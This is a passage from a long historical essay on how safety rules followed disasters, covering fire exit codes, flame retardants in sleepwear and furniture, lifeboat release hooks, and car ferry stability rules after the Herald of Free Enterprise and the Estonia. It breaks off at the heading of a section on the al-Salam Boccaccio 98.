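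The NFPA's standards at first dealt with one subject at a time, such as outside stairs in 1916 and factory workers in 1918. In the 1920s a national standards body asked the association for a code on exits "in all of its ramifications", according to a committee report reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 180* (2013). Frances Perkins, who had watched Triangle burn and later became US Secretary of Labor, sat on the committee. The committee published the Building Exits Code in 1927. The code was renamed in 1966 and later became the Life Safety Code, which covers most kinds of building. It has no legal force until a government adopts it, and for years many did not.

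### The Cocoanut Grove, 1942

The deadliest nightclub fire in American history killed 492 people at the Cocoanut Grove in Boston on 28 November 1942. Duval puts the crowd at over 1,000, in rooms with a reported capacity of about 600. The fire began in an artificial palm tree in the basement lounge and spread along the decorations. According to the fire department's report, quoted in JLC's *The Cocoanut Grove Fire*, the fire crossed the club within five minutes.

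Rescuers found about 200 bodies at the main entrance, where the crowd had jammed the revolving door, and another 100 at a door that opened inwards. A door near the main entrance would have let people from the basement reach the street without using the revolving door, but it was locked. Fire inspectors had reported sufficient exits and "no flammable decorations" eight days before the fire.

The Building Exits Code already covered almost all of this. The 1942 edition put nightclubs in the same class as theatres, rated fire as more likely in them, and required fireproof or treated decorations. The NFPA's committee had long considered revolving doors a menace. But many local governments did not count restaurants and nightclubs as places of public assembly, so their theatre rules did not apply to clubs. The danger should have been obvious after 23 April 1940, when 207 of about 700 people died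 at the Rhythm Club in Natchez, Mississippi. Dried Spanish moss hung from its ceiling, and its only exit was a 38-inch-wide door that opened inward.

After the Cocoanut Grove fire, local governments widened their definitions of public assembly, and many more adopted the Building Exits Code. Its 1946 edition added provisions on loose chairs in nightclubs, enclosed stairs and interior finishes. In 1949, the insurers' code began restricting wall and ceiling finishes that spread flame quickly in public buildings. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Assembly occupancy fires that wrote NFPA 101* shows a modern revolving door built to code, which has panels that fold flat and stands beside ordinary swinging doors.

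The new attention to nightclubs did little for people in hotels. On 7 December 1946 a fire killed 119 people at the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta, which had advertised itself as "absolutely fireproof" and had one staircase for all 15 floors. The attention did not reach every nightclub either. The Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky had no sprinklers and no alarm when it burned in 1977 with more than 2,400 people inside, and 164 people died. The NFPA did not require sprinklers in existing nightclubs until 2003, after a fire at The Station in Rhode Island killed 100 people, and then only in clubs holding more than 100.

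### Our Lady of the Angels, 1958

On 1 December 1958 a fire started in the basement of Our Lady of the Angels, a Catholic elementary school in Chicago. It rose through an open stairway and spread along the second floor, where smoke and heat trapped the children in their classrooms. Some jumped from windows about 25 feet above the ground. Ninety-two pupils and three nuns died.

The fire did not enter the first floor, where a closed door separated the stairs from the hallway. This difference between floors of the same building is unusually good evidence for enclosing stairs. WTTW, Chicago's public broadcaster, reports that the school had passed an inspection two months earlier because, as an older building, it was grandfathered out of some newer requirements. Rule-makers had already identified the danger. Electrical Contractor's *The Fire That Changed Prevention* notes that the Building Exits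 Code already contained the measures that authorities adopted after the fire, including two exits per floor and monthly drills. Investigators of the Collinwood fire had recommended sprinklers in every school fifty years before, but the National Fallen Firefighters Foundation records that this did not happen.

This time old schools had to change too. Chicago passed an ordinance requiring improvements such as sprinklers, and an NFPA survey found that 16,500 American schools had made major safety improvements by 1960. The NFPA revised its code extensively in response to the fire and to follow-up tests by the Los Angeles Fire Department. According to Fire Engineering's *Our Lady of the Angels Fire, Part 2*, regulators also applied the stronger rules to other public buildings.

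Old apartment houses and hotels often still had open stairs. In 1970 a fire killed 19 people at the Ponet Square Hotel, built in Los Angeles around 1910. The city then ordered owners of buildings with two or more storeys to enclose the stairs and fit fire doors. In 1973 the Stratford Apartments caught fire while its owners were renovating it to comply, and more than 20 people died.

HUD's history compares exempting old buildings to vaccinating only newborn babies and waiting for everyone else to die, but says this may be the cheapest policy, since adding or widening stairs can mean rebuilding much of the structure. The best defence of the codes is how much the problem shrank. In 1900 firefighters considered it a success to confine a fire to one city block, but by 1981 a fire that spread beyond one room was considered a failure. Better water supplies and fire departments contributed to this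 improvement, and the history says nobody really knows how to measure fire safety.

### Tris in children's sleepwear

Building codes mostly did not cover a building's contents, including clothes and furniture. In the early 1970s the federal government began to require that children's sleepwear resist a small flame. Manufacturers could choose how to pass the test, and many treated the fabric with tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, a flame retardant known as Tris.

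About two-thirds of the Tris made in the United States in the 1970s went into fabrics for children's clothing, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*. The chemical could make up 5 to 10% of the fabric's weight, so a 200-gram pair of pyjamas could have contained 10 to 20 grams of it, worn next to a child's skin all night.

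Tris caused mutations in bacteria and tumours in mice that ate it. *Identification of New Candidate Genes and Chemicals Related to Esophageal Cancer* summarises older research in which putting Tris on the skin of female mice damaged their skin, mouths and lungs. In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned it from children's clothing. The evidence of cancer came from animals, so nobody can say how many children Tris harmed, if any.

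The commission kept the flammability standard, and manufacturers met it without Tris by using other fibres and treatments. But the standard had not required anyone to check a treatment for toxicity before using it. Other fire precautions had the same flaw. HUD's history lists asbestos insulation and carbon tetrachloride extinguishers alongside Tris. According to that history, the people who wrote the original rule were rarely the ones who corrected it.

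### TB 117 and furniture

California's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), which dates from 1975, required the filling in upholstered furniture, typically polyurethane foam, to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Fires involving upholstered furniture account for about 25% of deaths in American house fires, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*.

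But the flame test was a poor imitation of a burning sofa. It held a "candle-like" flame directly against the foam, whereas the foam in a sofa has a cover. If the cover catches fire, the foam faces a much larger flame, and foam that resists a candle for 12 seconds may not resist that. Many furniture fires also begin with a cigarette smouldering in the upholstery rather than with a flame. TB 117 therefore overfitted a laboratory test. If small flames held directly against foam had started a tenth of fatal furniture fires, foam that never ignited in this way would have prevented only 2.5% of deaths in house fires.

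TB 117 didn't specify a chemical, but manufacturers usually met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* explains that many treated all the furniture they sold in the United States to avoid making a separate line for California. The most common choice was PentaBDE, a mixture of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). American and Canadian manufacturers used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* describes one couch whose foam was still about 4% PentaBDE by weight after more than two decades.

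PentaBDE does not bind chemically to the foam, so it escapes and collects in house dust. Young children take in more of the dust because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that levels in California house dust were 7 to 10 times those elsewhere in the United States and Canada, and calls the exposure a possible "unintended consequence of government regulation". Americans had up to ten times as much PBDE in their bodies as Europeans.

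The evidence of harm is less certain than the evidence of exposure. Laboratory and animal studies have linked PBDEs to cancer, hormone disruption, reproductive problems and impaired brain development. Studies of people have found associations with type 2 diabetes, but these don't show that the chemicals caused the disease. Still, Birnbaum and Bergman (2010), in *Brominated and Chlorinated Flame Retardants*, report that nearly 150 scientists from 22 countries had signed a statement of concern about the wider family of chemicals.

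Researchers also questioned whether the amounts of retardant used in furniture made it noticeably less flammable. Fire statistics could not easily answer this because treated furniture was sold nationwide, leaving few American homes without it to compare with California's, and smoke detectors were spreading at the same time. HUD's history estimated that about half of all households had a smoke detector by 1981.

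American industry phased out PentaBDE in 2004, and California had banned it by 2008. But the state kept TB 117, the reason manufacturers used flame retardants, so they replaced PentaBDE with other retardants. They turned to chlorinated compounds and eventually to organophosphorus ones, whose hazards are still not well understood, according to *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies*.

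California revised the bulletin in 2013, replacing the flame test with a test of whether materials resist a smouldering cigarette. *Pruning chemicals from the green building landscape* notes that studies of exposure had contributed to the decision. From January 2014, furniture could pass without added flame retardants, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*.

The regulators of 1975 were responding to a real cause of death, and the evidence against PBDEs became clear only around 2003. That excuses the original rule more than the delay in changing it. By 1977, Tris, a flame retardant used in household goods, was already a suspected carcinogen, but California kept its flame test for another 36 years.

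There is still some case for an open-flame test, because candles and lighters start fires and the revised bulletin no longer tests for them. Britain faces a similar choice over its own furniture rules. In *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* (2023), Whaley, Wattam and colleagues set out to help the government reduce the use of flame retardants while keeping a high level of fire safety, and they describe doing both as challenging.

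## 1980 to 2013: Lifeboat hooks that opened too easily

From 1986 an international treaty required new ships to carry lifeboats with hooks that could open while the boat was still hanging from them. Some of those hooks opened by accident, dropping the boat with its crew inside. Nobody knows how many people flame retardants harmed, but the harm from these falls is easier to count.

### The Alexander L. Kielland

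On 27 March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a drilling platform that housed workers on the Ekofisk oil field in the North Sea, lost one of its five legs in rough seas and capsized within 20 minutes. The Norwegian report *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the authorities' work* says 123 people died and 89 survived. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *What caused the Alexander L. Kielland-accident?*, the commission of inquiry blamed a fatigue crack in a brace between the legs, at a small weld that held a sonar mounting.

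Unlike the Titanic, the platform had enough lifeboat seats. Ships and Oil's *The Alexander L Kielland Disaster* counts seven boats with 50 seats each, for 212 people. But a lifeboat hangs from two sets of wires, called falls, one at each end, and the hooks on these boats would let go only once the boat was in the water. In high waves the falls may not be slack at both ends at once. The Nautical Institute's *The lifeboat imbroglio* quotes the Norwegian report on one boat that came down upside down as the platform capsized, after its hooks had opened "in some way or another".

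In *Guidelines for the fitting and use of Fall Preventer Devices (FPDs)* (2009), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the SOLAS convention, attributed some of the deaths to the lack of any way to release a boat while its weight was on the hook. It said that, in response, SOLAS was amended in 1983 to require on-load hooks, which can open under load, on ships built after 1 July 1986.

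The Kielland accident was only one of the reasons for on-load hooks. *Development of Lifeboat Design* (Peachey and Pollard, 2006), a study for Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, explains that lifeboats and their gear had grown larger and heavier. Crews had to unhook both ends by hand at the same moment, sometimes while waves lifted the boat or the ship was still moving.

### How the hook opens by accident

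A typical on-load hook turns on a pin. The boat's weight pulls down on the pin while the falls pull up on the hook slightly to one side of it, so the load tends to swing the hook open. The hook's tail prevents this by resting against a cam, a short shaft with a flat face. When the coxswain pulls a lever, a cable turns the cam, the tail slips past it and the hook swings open.

The tail also pushes on the cam, slightly off its centre. This tends to turn the cam towards the open position, and only friction, the cable and the lever hold it still. The turning effect is the force times its distance from the centre. As an illustration, suppose the tail pushes with 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a tonne, and the mechanism can resist 30 newton-metres. With the cam fully closed and the push 1 mm off centre, the turning effect is 10 newton-metres and the hook stays shut. If the cam stops a little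 short of fully closed, so that the push is 5 mm off centre, the turning effect is 50 newton-metres and the cam starts to turn. The distance grows as it turns, so the hook opens completely.

The cam can stop short because the crew reset it badly. They have to close both hooks again after every launch, before the winch lifts the boat out of the water. Salt and rust can also jam the cable. A worn pin lets the hook ride up, which lengthens the distance even when the cam is fully closed. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates accidents at sea for the British government, described all of these problems in *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001). It also found that crews often did not understand the hooks. Manuals were hard to follow, and on some boats important parts of the mechanism sat in the dark below the bottom boards.

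Peachey and Pollard call a hook of this kind "unstable" because only its operating mechanism keeps it shut. They consider instability the main cause of almost all the more serious lifeboat accidents.

### The Hoegh Duke, 1992

On 20 August 1992 the crew of the bulk carrier Hoegh Duke held a routine lifeboat drill while berthed at Surabaya, Indonesia. Twelve men were in the starboard boat. As it began to descend, the aft hook opened and the boat swung down from its forward hook, which then tore loose. The boat fell about 35 feet and landed upside down. Six men died, and the other six went to hospital.

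MAIB's *Report of the Investigation into the Lifeboat Accident* traces the fault to the previous drill, on 5 June. Salt and rust had partly seized the aft cable, and the crew had not managed to turn the cam fully back. Hammer marks on the mechanism indicated that it had been hard to reset before. Friction held the hook shut while the crew hoisted the boat and for the next 11 weeks, until the load and vibration of lowering overcame it. In a workshop, investigators set the hook in the same half-closed position, loaded it and hammered the lifting ring to imitate vibration. The cam moved towards release every time, and in one test the hook opened.

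The release gear had three safety devices. One blocked the lever until the boat was afloat, another was a safety pin, and the third was a pair of slots that held the handle. All three worked by locking the linkage in its fully reset position. The aft linkage had stopped short of that position, so none of them locked it.

The ship's managers had neglected the hooks. The maintenance plan left them out, and the crew did not know that the maker had published a manual. After a lifeboat with the same type of hook came loose in September 1985, the maker had moved the safety pin on later sets so that it would go in only if the linkage was fully reset. Nobody had made that change on the Hoegh Duke.

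The ship's keel was laid in 1982, so the 1986 rule did not require it to carry on-load hooks. Its hooks dated from 1983 and were of a type that met the new SOLAS amendments. The accident therefore shows what a compliant hook could do, but it is weaker evidence that the rule itself caused deaths, since the ship had such hooks without being required to.

### Deaths in drills and lives saved

MAIB's 2001 study covered ten years of accidents that it had investigated or received reports of. Two surveys by tanker-industry bodies, in 1994 and 2000, covered similar accidents, and two shipowners gave their own records to Peachey and Pollard.

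| Count | Incidents | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIB, on-load hooks only | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| MAIB, all lifeboat gear | 125 | 12 | 80 or 87 |
| Tanker-industry survey, 1994 | 92 | 2 incidents with deaths | 41% of incidents |
| Tanker owner, 178 ship-years | 58 | 0 | 6 incidents with injuries |
| Another owner, 9 ships over 6 years | 10 | 0 | 19 |

MAIB reports 87 injuries in its text but 80 in its table. The higher figure appears to include seven injuries from incidents with davits (the cranes that hold the boats), though MAIB says nobody was hurt in those incidents. MAIB also says the 12 deaths were 16% of all deaths on merchant ships in its records. That is 12 divided by the 73 other deaths. The correct share is 12 out of 85, or 14%.

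Hooks caused more deaths than any other part of the launching gear, but six of the seven came from one accident, almost certainly the Hoegh Duke. The other man died during a hook test. MAIB's figures show that a hook failure can be deadly, but two fatal accidents are too few to give a reliable death rate. According to the insurer Steamship Mutual, the survey of 2000 also found that most lifeboat accidents happened in drills and maintenance, and that the most frequent equipment cause was failure of the quick-release mechanism.

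Peachey and Pollard estimated the risk of death at very roughly one in 100 a year, which British safety guidance would class as intolerable. This is too high because they treated a rate per ship as the risk to one person. They took the two owners' incidents, none of which had killed anyone, and multiplied by the ratio of deaths to incidents or injuries in MAIB's data, which gave 0.006 to 0.020 deaths per ship per year. Spread over a crew of 25, that is between one in 4,000 and one in 1,250 for each person, which the same guidance would class as tolerable if reduced as far as practicable. Even the rate per ship looks too high. One manufacturer mentioned as many as 60,000 ships with lifeboats, and at those rates 360 to 1,200 people would die every year. An undated Lloyd's List article, *Call for IMO to standardise ships' on-load release hooks*, attributes "hundreds of deaths and injuries" to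 the hooks in all the years since 1986.

In ten years, MAIB had not received a single report of a ship using its lifeboats in an evacuation, so it had no reported rescues to weigh against these deaths. It did know of such evacuations from foreign ships, including the cruise ship Sun Vista, from which everyone escaped in calm weather in the Malacca Strait on 20 May 1999. In a passage reproduced by the Nautical Institute, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau notes that lifeboats have saved many lives.

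But the rule should be judged by how many people survived because a hook opened under load when an older one would have held, not by how many people lifeboats saved. MAIB's study does not estimate that number. Such cases may be rare, while SOLAS required crews to launch each boat every three months. A ship with two boats would therefore make 200 drill launches in 25 years. If a hook failed once in 10,000 launches (an assumed rate), about one ship in 50 would drop a boat during its working life.

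Fear of the hooks also affected drills. NUMAST, a British union of ships' officers, advised its members to lower boats empty and climb down to them. One shipowner told Peachey and Pollard that people had recently refused to board a lifeboat. Crews who avoid the boats in drills will be less able to use them in an emergency.

### From warnings to replacement

IMO began in June 1996 by adopting a code that required "special mechanical protection" against accidental release, where SOLAS had asked only for "adequate protection". The code applied only to equipment on new ships, so existing ships could keep their hooks. In 2001 MAIB recommended that IMO study whether ships still needed lifeboats at all, since modern radio brings help quickly and survivors seldom have to sail to land. Over the next few years IMO issued guidance on servicing and safer drills. By 2006 SOLAS no longer required anyone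 to be aboard a lifeboat while the crew lowered and recovered it in a drill.

IMO's 2009 guidelines covered fall preventers, which are locking pins or synthetic straps that hold the boat if the hook opens. Straps must have a breaking strength at least six times the weight of the fully loaded boat. IMO advised against wire and chain because they do not absorb shocks. A preventer brings back a little of the old danger, because the crew must remove it before the boat can get away. On some tankers nobody can release it from inside the boat, and IMO accepted that crews there might have to leave it off in a real emergency.

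The main correction came in May 2011, when IMO amended SOLAS and the equipment code. IMO's *Guidelines for Evaluation and Replacement of Lifeboat Release and Retrieval Systems* (2011) called for national authorities to evaluate every existing type of hook by 1 July 2013. If a type failed, owners had to replace or modify those hooks by the ship's first scheduled dry-docking after 1 July 2014, and no later than 1 July 2019. This applied to ships of any age, as the US Coast Guard told American owners.

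The test in the guidelines addresses the fault that made the Hoegh Duke's boat fall. Testers load the hook to its full working load and release it 50 times, then take it apart and record the wear. Next they disconnect the hook from its cable and lever and load it ten times to 1.1 times its working load, and it has to stay shut. Finally they reconnect the mechanism and check that it still releases under load. In June 2017 IMO's *Amendments to the Guidelines for Evaluation and Replacement* (2017) added a way to check backing plates and bolts that are not made of corrosion-resistant material.

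### Whether the rule was at fault

Manufacturers told Peachey and Pollard that most problems came from poor maintenance and training. The Hoegh Duke accident partly supports them, since a working cable or the repositioned pin would probably have prevented it. But the ship's hooks allowed no more than 1 mm of wear on the edge of the tail, and MAIB thought it unreasonable to rely on anyone measuring that accurately on board. Peachey and Pollard conclude that better training and maintenance would not be enough, because tired crews on unfamiliar ships will make mistakes and a single mistake could drop the boat.

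A better defence of the requirement is that SOLAS never called for an unstable hook. Peachey and Pollard watched a demonstration of an offshore survival capsule whose weight held its hook closed, and they reviewed a Canadian lifeboat hook that worked on a similar principle. Both hooks could still release under load. NUMAST thought on-load hooks were more trouble than they were worth, but the two consultants judged that the size of modern boats and the danger of unhooking them in waves were strong reasons to use on-load hooks. IMO evidently agreed, because its 2011 test still requires a hook to open under load.

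The rule-makers specified how the hook should work in an emergency but neglected everything else it had to do. Lloyd's List says they cared more about easy release than about preventing accidental release. SOLAS set no level of reliability, and one manufacturer said low profit margins gave firms little reason to do better than the minimum. Some governments did not require an interlock to prevent early release, and MAIB held them responsible for the accidents that followed. In this respect the rule did overfit the Kielland accident. It was written for a crew that had to escape once, but most crews would use the hooks only in drills, where they also had to close them again and hoist the boat back up.

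New designs could still have the same fault years later. After a lifeboat fell about 70 feet, killing one person and injuring two, the US Coast Guard investigated its release mechanism, which had come on the market in 2000. The lever could sit in the locked position when the hook was not properly engaged.

The delay is harder to excuse than the original drafting. The September 1985 accident happened ten months before the requirement took effect, and the British Department of Transport learned of the maker's modification. In October 1994 MAIB recommended research to reconsider the hooks' design and possibly the need for them. IMO did not order the replacement of unsafe hooks on existing ships until 2011, and some owners had until 2019 to comply.

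## 1987 to 2026: Car ferry rules after the Herald of Free Enterprise and the Estonia

For years after IMO tightened the standard for new lifeboat hooks, owners of existing ships could keep unsafe ones. Owners of existing car ferries could likewise keep weak bow doors. Governments rewrote the rules on ferry doors after 193 people died on the Herald of Free Enterprise in 1987. The Herald had sailed with its bow doors open, so the new rules were meant to make sure crews shut them. The Estonia was one of the ferries with weak bow doors. Its crew had shut them, but on 28 September 1994 waves tore off the bow visor and 852 people died.

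### Why a little water can capsize a ferry

A roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) ferry has large doors at its ends, so vehicles can drive on at one port and off at the next. Walls across the vehicle deck would block the vehicles, so the deck is usually one open space almost as long and wide as the ship. Kuo and Vassalos, in *Ro Ro passenger ferry safety*, call this open deck the design's Achilles' heel, because even a small amount of water on it can overcome the ship's ability to right itself.

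As in the Eastland's ballast tanks, loose water reduces a ship's stability in proportion to the cube of the water's width, and on a car deck the water can spread across nearly the whole ship. A ferry of 9,000 tonnes might have a metacentric height of two metres and a car deck 120 metres long and 20 metres wide. Water covering the whole deck would reduce the metacentric height by about nine metres, so the ferry could not stay upright. It would lean until the water had collected along one side. A wall down the middle of the deck would cut the loss to a quarter.

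The more water there is, the further the ferry leans. The water's weight acts about eight metres from the centre line and tilts the ferry. The ferry resists with a force that grows with the angle, and it settles at the angle where the two balance.

| Average depth of water over the deck | Weight of water | Approximate lean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 240 tonnes | 6 degrees |
| 20 cm | 480 tonnes | 12 degrees |
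| 30 cm | 720 tonnes | 18 degrees |
| 50 cm | 1,200 tonnes | 28 degrees |

These estimates leave out the extra weight's effect on how deep the ship floats and how high its centre of gravity is. They are probably too optimistic at larger angles, because vehicles start to slide and openings in the ship's side go under water.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The Herald left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover on the evening of 6 March 1987 with about 460 passengers, 80 crew and 128 vehicles. The sea was calm. The crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, which Kuo and Vassalos attribute to overwork, and nobody on the bridge could easily see whether the doors were shut. The ship was also floating low at the bow. It reached 14 knots and turned, and water ran onto the car deck. Four minutes after leaving the harbour it lurched to 30 degrees and then rolled onto its side. Only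 the shallow water kept it from sinking completely. The death toll was 193, according to MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, although the official inquiry had confirmed only 188 when it reported that September.

A rough calculation shows why it happened so fast. Fourteen knots is about seven metres a second, so if water stood half a metre deep in a doorway six metres wide, about 20 tonnes could enter every second. The imaginary ferry would have half a metre of water on its deck in about a minute.

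The company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before the Herald capsized, according to UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. Staff reported some of these near misses to managers, but nobody told the captains of the other ferries. The company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors, and the Herald's captain, like earlier captains, assumed the ship was ready unless somebody reported a problem. Crews had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’* reported from the inquiry that one manager replied, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?"

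The Herald also had some of the same problems as the Eastland. Its owners had modified it over the years, so nobody knew exactly where its centre of gravity was, and its gauges did not measure its draught accurately. It was well over its maximum weight when it sailed, though Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, did not think this triggered the disaster.

### The first rules

Britain proposed a list of emergency measures to IMO, which adopted the first of them in April 1988. IMO's *Safety of ro-ro ferries* describes the new requirements. Ferries needed indicators on the bridge for every door that could cause major flooding if left open, and a way to detect leaks through those doors, such as television monitoring. Crews also had to watch the vehicle deck for water, fire and shifting vehicles. The rules took effect in October 1989, the earliest date SOLAS allowed.

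IMO adopted a second set of rules in October 1988, at a special session that Britain requested and paid for. Cargo doors now had to stay locked from one berth to the next, and owners had to weigh their ships at least every five years to check whether they had grown heavier. The most important change was a stability standard for damaged passenger ships, known as SOLAS 90. After flooding, a ship could lean no more than 15 degrees before any measures to level it.

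The Herald disaster led to the adoption of the SOLAS 90 standard, but the standard addressed capsizing after collision damage, and the Herald was undamaged before it flooded. Work on the standard had begun after the ferry European Gateway capsized following a collision in 1982 and came to rest on its side in shallow water. Five people died in that accident.

SOLAS 90 at first covered only ships built after 29 April 1990. In April 1992 IMO adopted a slightly weaker version for existing ferries, to be phased in over 11 years from 1 October 1994, three days after the Estonia sank.

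The Herald disaster also influenced rules unrelated to doors. In 1989 IMO issued guidelines on how shipping companies should manage safety, prompted by several accidents in which managers had been at fault. The guidelines grew into the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became mandatory under amendments adopted in 1994. The code is broad and goal-based. It requires each company to write down its safety procedures and to name someone ashore who can go directly to top management. If the code had existed in 1987, reports of ferries sailing with open doors could have gone to this person.

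### The Estonia

The Estonia was sailing from Tallinn to Stockholm with 989 people on board. Its bow was closed by a visor, a heavy steel nose that swung upwards on hinges. Behind the visor, a ramp folded down for vehicles and served as the inner door. The top of the ramp fitted into a housing inside the visor. In 1997 the official commission blamed the failure of the bow, but doubts persisted. In 2020 a television documentary showed unexplained holes in the hull, so Estonian, Swedish and Finnish investigators returned to the wreck. They concluded that rocks on the seabed had made the holes (Johnson, *Bow failure caused 1994 Estonia ferry disaster, final report shows*, December 2025). They also found no trace of an explosion or a collision.

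*Final Report of Preliminary Assessment of New Findings on MV ESTONIA Accident* (Roosipuu, Rikson and Zachau, 2025) gives the following sequence. The ferry was making about 14.5 knots into waves with a significant height (the average of the highest third) of about four metres. This was an ordinary autumn gale, although the ship had met similar conditions on that route only once or twice. The waves broke the bow visor's locks and then its hinges. Soon after 01:00 the visor fell off and pulled the ramp fully open, because the top of the ramp sat in a housing on the visor.

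Water swept onto the Estonia's car deck and sloshed from side to side as the ship rolled. When enough had built up, it stayed on the starboard side, and the ship suddenly leaned and could not recover. Some water also ran below through sliding doors in the middle of the deck, which the designers had meant to stop fire, not water. The officers turned the ship to port, which added to the lean but also pointed the open bow away from the wind. This slowed the flooding and gave several hundred people time to reach the open deck. Then the sea reached the ventilation openings and the windows. The crew could not lower the lifeboats because the ship was leaning too far, and only 137 people survived.

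The ship had both kinds of equipment that the 1988 rules called for, but the officers did not learn from either what had happened. The indicator lamps on the bridge did not show that the visor had gone, because of where the designers had put the sensors, and the bottom lock had no lamp at all. A television camera covered the ramp, and crew members in the engine control room saw on their screen that water was coming in around the ramp's edges. But the officers could see neither the bridge's screen nor the visor from where they steered the ship. They had received two reports of metallic noises from the bow and had sent someone to investigate, but they did not slow down.

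### Whether the Herald rules overfitted

The door rules were written for a crew that forgets to close the doors, and they did not address how the Estonia's door failed. A sensor that shows whether someone has closed a door may not show whether the sea has torn it off. The indicator lamps may also have created a new hazard, since officers who trust them have less reason to look elsewhere. Roosipuu and colleagues call the lamps misleading.

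It is hard to tell how much that mattered. The visor pulled the ramp open as it broke away, so even a perfect lamp would have come on only as the sea began to pour in. A warning at that moment might have led the officers to slow down, turn and call the passengers out a few minutes sooner. That would not have saved the ship, but it might have saved many of the people who died because they could not get out in time.

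Stronger locks might have kept the Estonia's bow from failing. The designers had assumed a load roughly equal to what the sea is thought to have exerted that night, and added no margin for anything worse. They had also assumed that the two hinges and three locks would share the load equally, which attachments of this kind rarely do. The shipyard then made some of the parts smaller than the design required, used weaker steel and welded them badly. Roosipuu and colleagues calculated that if the crew had also used the manual locks, which were meant as a reserve, the bow would have withstood 19% to 23% more load but could still have failed in realistic waves.

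In 1982 the association of classification societies, the private bodies that set technical standards for ships, adopted rules requiring each lock to withstand about twice the load assumed for the Estonia's. The rules did not cover existing ships such as the Estonia, which had been delivered two years earlier. Since 1978, one German society had used a formula that gave three times the load assumed for the Estonia's locks. The engineer Carlsson estimated in 2007 that the visor would have needed 20 locks of the kind fitted, rather than three, to meet the association's rules. These figures differ widely, but by any of them the Estonia's locks were much too weak.

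The Estonia also broke a rule that did apply to it. SOLAS required a second barrier behind the bow, about 4.5 metres behind the ramp. The builders could have complied by moving the ramp back, clear of the visor, or by adding a separate door, which would probably have held back much of the water when the ramp fell. The Finnish authorities accepted the layout in practice but never recorded an exemption. One would have limited the ferry to waters within 20 nautical miles of land, so it could not have sailed between Tallinn and Stockholm.

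Each inspecting body had reason to think another was responsible for the bow. Finnish law excused the government from surveying the hulls of ships that held valid certificates from a classification society. The Estonia's society, Bureau Veritas, had no authority from Finland to check compliance with SOLAS. Neither examined the bow visor's locks for approval. Once the ship had its certificates, later inspectors had little reason to examine the locks. Swedish port inspectors checked the Estonia five times in Stockholm and found an average of one fault per visit, but their procedure did not cover drawings, welds or structural strength.

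The Estonia would probably have reached Stockholm if it had had the second barrier and locks that met the 1982 standard. Grandfathering and weak approval therefore explain more of the disaster than the Herald rules do.

Still, the rule-makers of 1988 could have known that bow doors were weak as well as sometimes left open. The Maritime Executive's *Investigation reaffirms bow visor theory for sinking of the Estonia* quotes a 1974 safety report, which found that "nearly all locking devices of bow doors on existing vessels are too weak." Waves had damaged visors on many ships. One was the Diana II, which had the same bow design as the Estonia and was damaged in January 1993. Nobody collected and analysed these incidents across the industry, so the Estonia's crew probably knew nothing about them. Owners regarded heavy-weather damage as routine, and strengthening the locks cost money and took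 ferries out of service. A previous owner of the Estonia had got a quote for stronger locks but did not tell the next owner.

Knowledge of the near misses had stayed inside the Herald's company, and knowledge of the visor incidents had stayed with the individual owners. Kuo and Vassalos later sent a questionnaire to people working in maritime safety, and 76% of respondents agreed that near misses receive too little attention.

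### The 1995 conference and the Stockholm Agreement

Six days after the Estonia sank, IMO's secretary-general, William O'Neil, proposed a panel of experts on ferry safety, and in November 1995 a conference adopted the resulting amendments, which this time covered existing ships. The worst-performing ferries had to meet SOLAS 90 in full by October 1998, and those that came within 2.5% of it had until October 2005. Ferries carrying 400 or more passengers had to be able to survive with two main compartments flooded. IMO's assembly also adopted a resolution on the strength and locking of bow doors, which dealt directly with the Estonia's fault. IIMS's *MV Estonia investigation closed as incident due to bow failure* credits the disaster with common rules on bow structure and the reinforcement of existing ships.

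SOLAS 90 allowed for some water on the car deck, but only as much as waves of about 1.5 metres would bring in. The conference let groups of countries agree on something stricter. On 28 February 1996 eight northern European countries did so in Stockholm, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) restates what they agreed. (IMO uses the name "Stockholm Agreement" for a deal of 1993, in which five countries decided that existing ferries on most of their routes must meet the full SOLAS 90 standard.)

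Under the 1996 agreement, a damaged ferry must stay afloat and stable with a layer of water on its car deck. The depth of the layer depends on the waves in the sea area and on the residual freeboard, which is the height of the damaged car deck above the water outside. The maximum is half a metre:

depth = 0.5 m × (2.0 − freeboard) ÷ 1.7 × (wave height − 1.5) ÷ 2.5

Heights are in metres. Freeboards below 0.3 metres count as 0.3, and wave heights above four metres count as four. The depth is zero if the freeboard is at least two metres or the waves are no higher than 1.5 metres. A ferry with one metre of freeboard in an area with three-metre waves must survive with about 18 centimetres of water on its deck. Half a metre of water across the whole deck would make the imaginary ferry lean by 28 degrees, so a ship like that would need a more stable hull or deck barriers to pass.

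The Stockholm Agreement covers damage from a collision, although neither the Herald nor the Estonia had collided with anything. It addresses the danger that the two disasters shared with a collision, water on the car deck, and leaves out the details of how the water got there. That is a good way to avoid overfitting. The drawback was that the agreement at first applied only to northern European waters. In 2003 the European Union extended its requirements to international ferry services throughout EU territory.

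### The al-Salam Boccaccio 98

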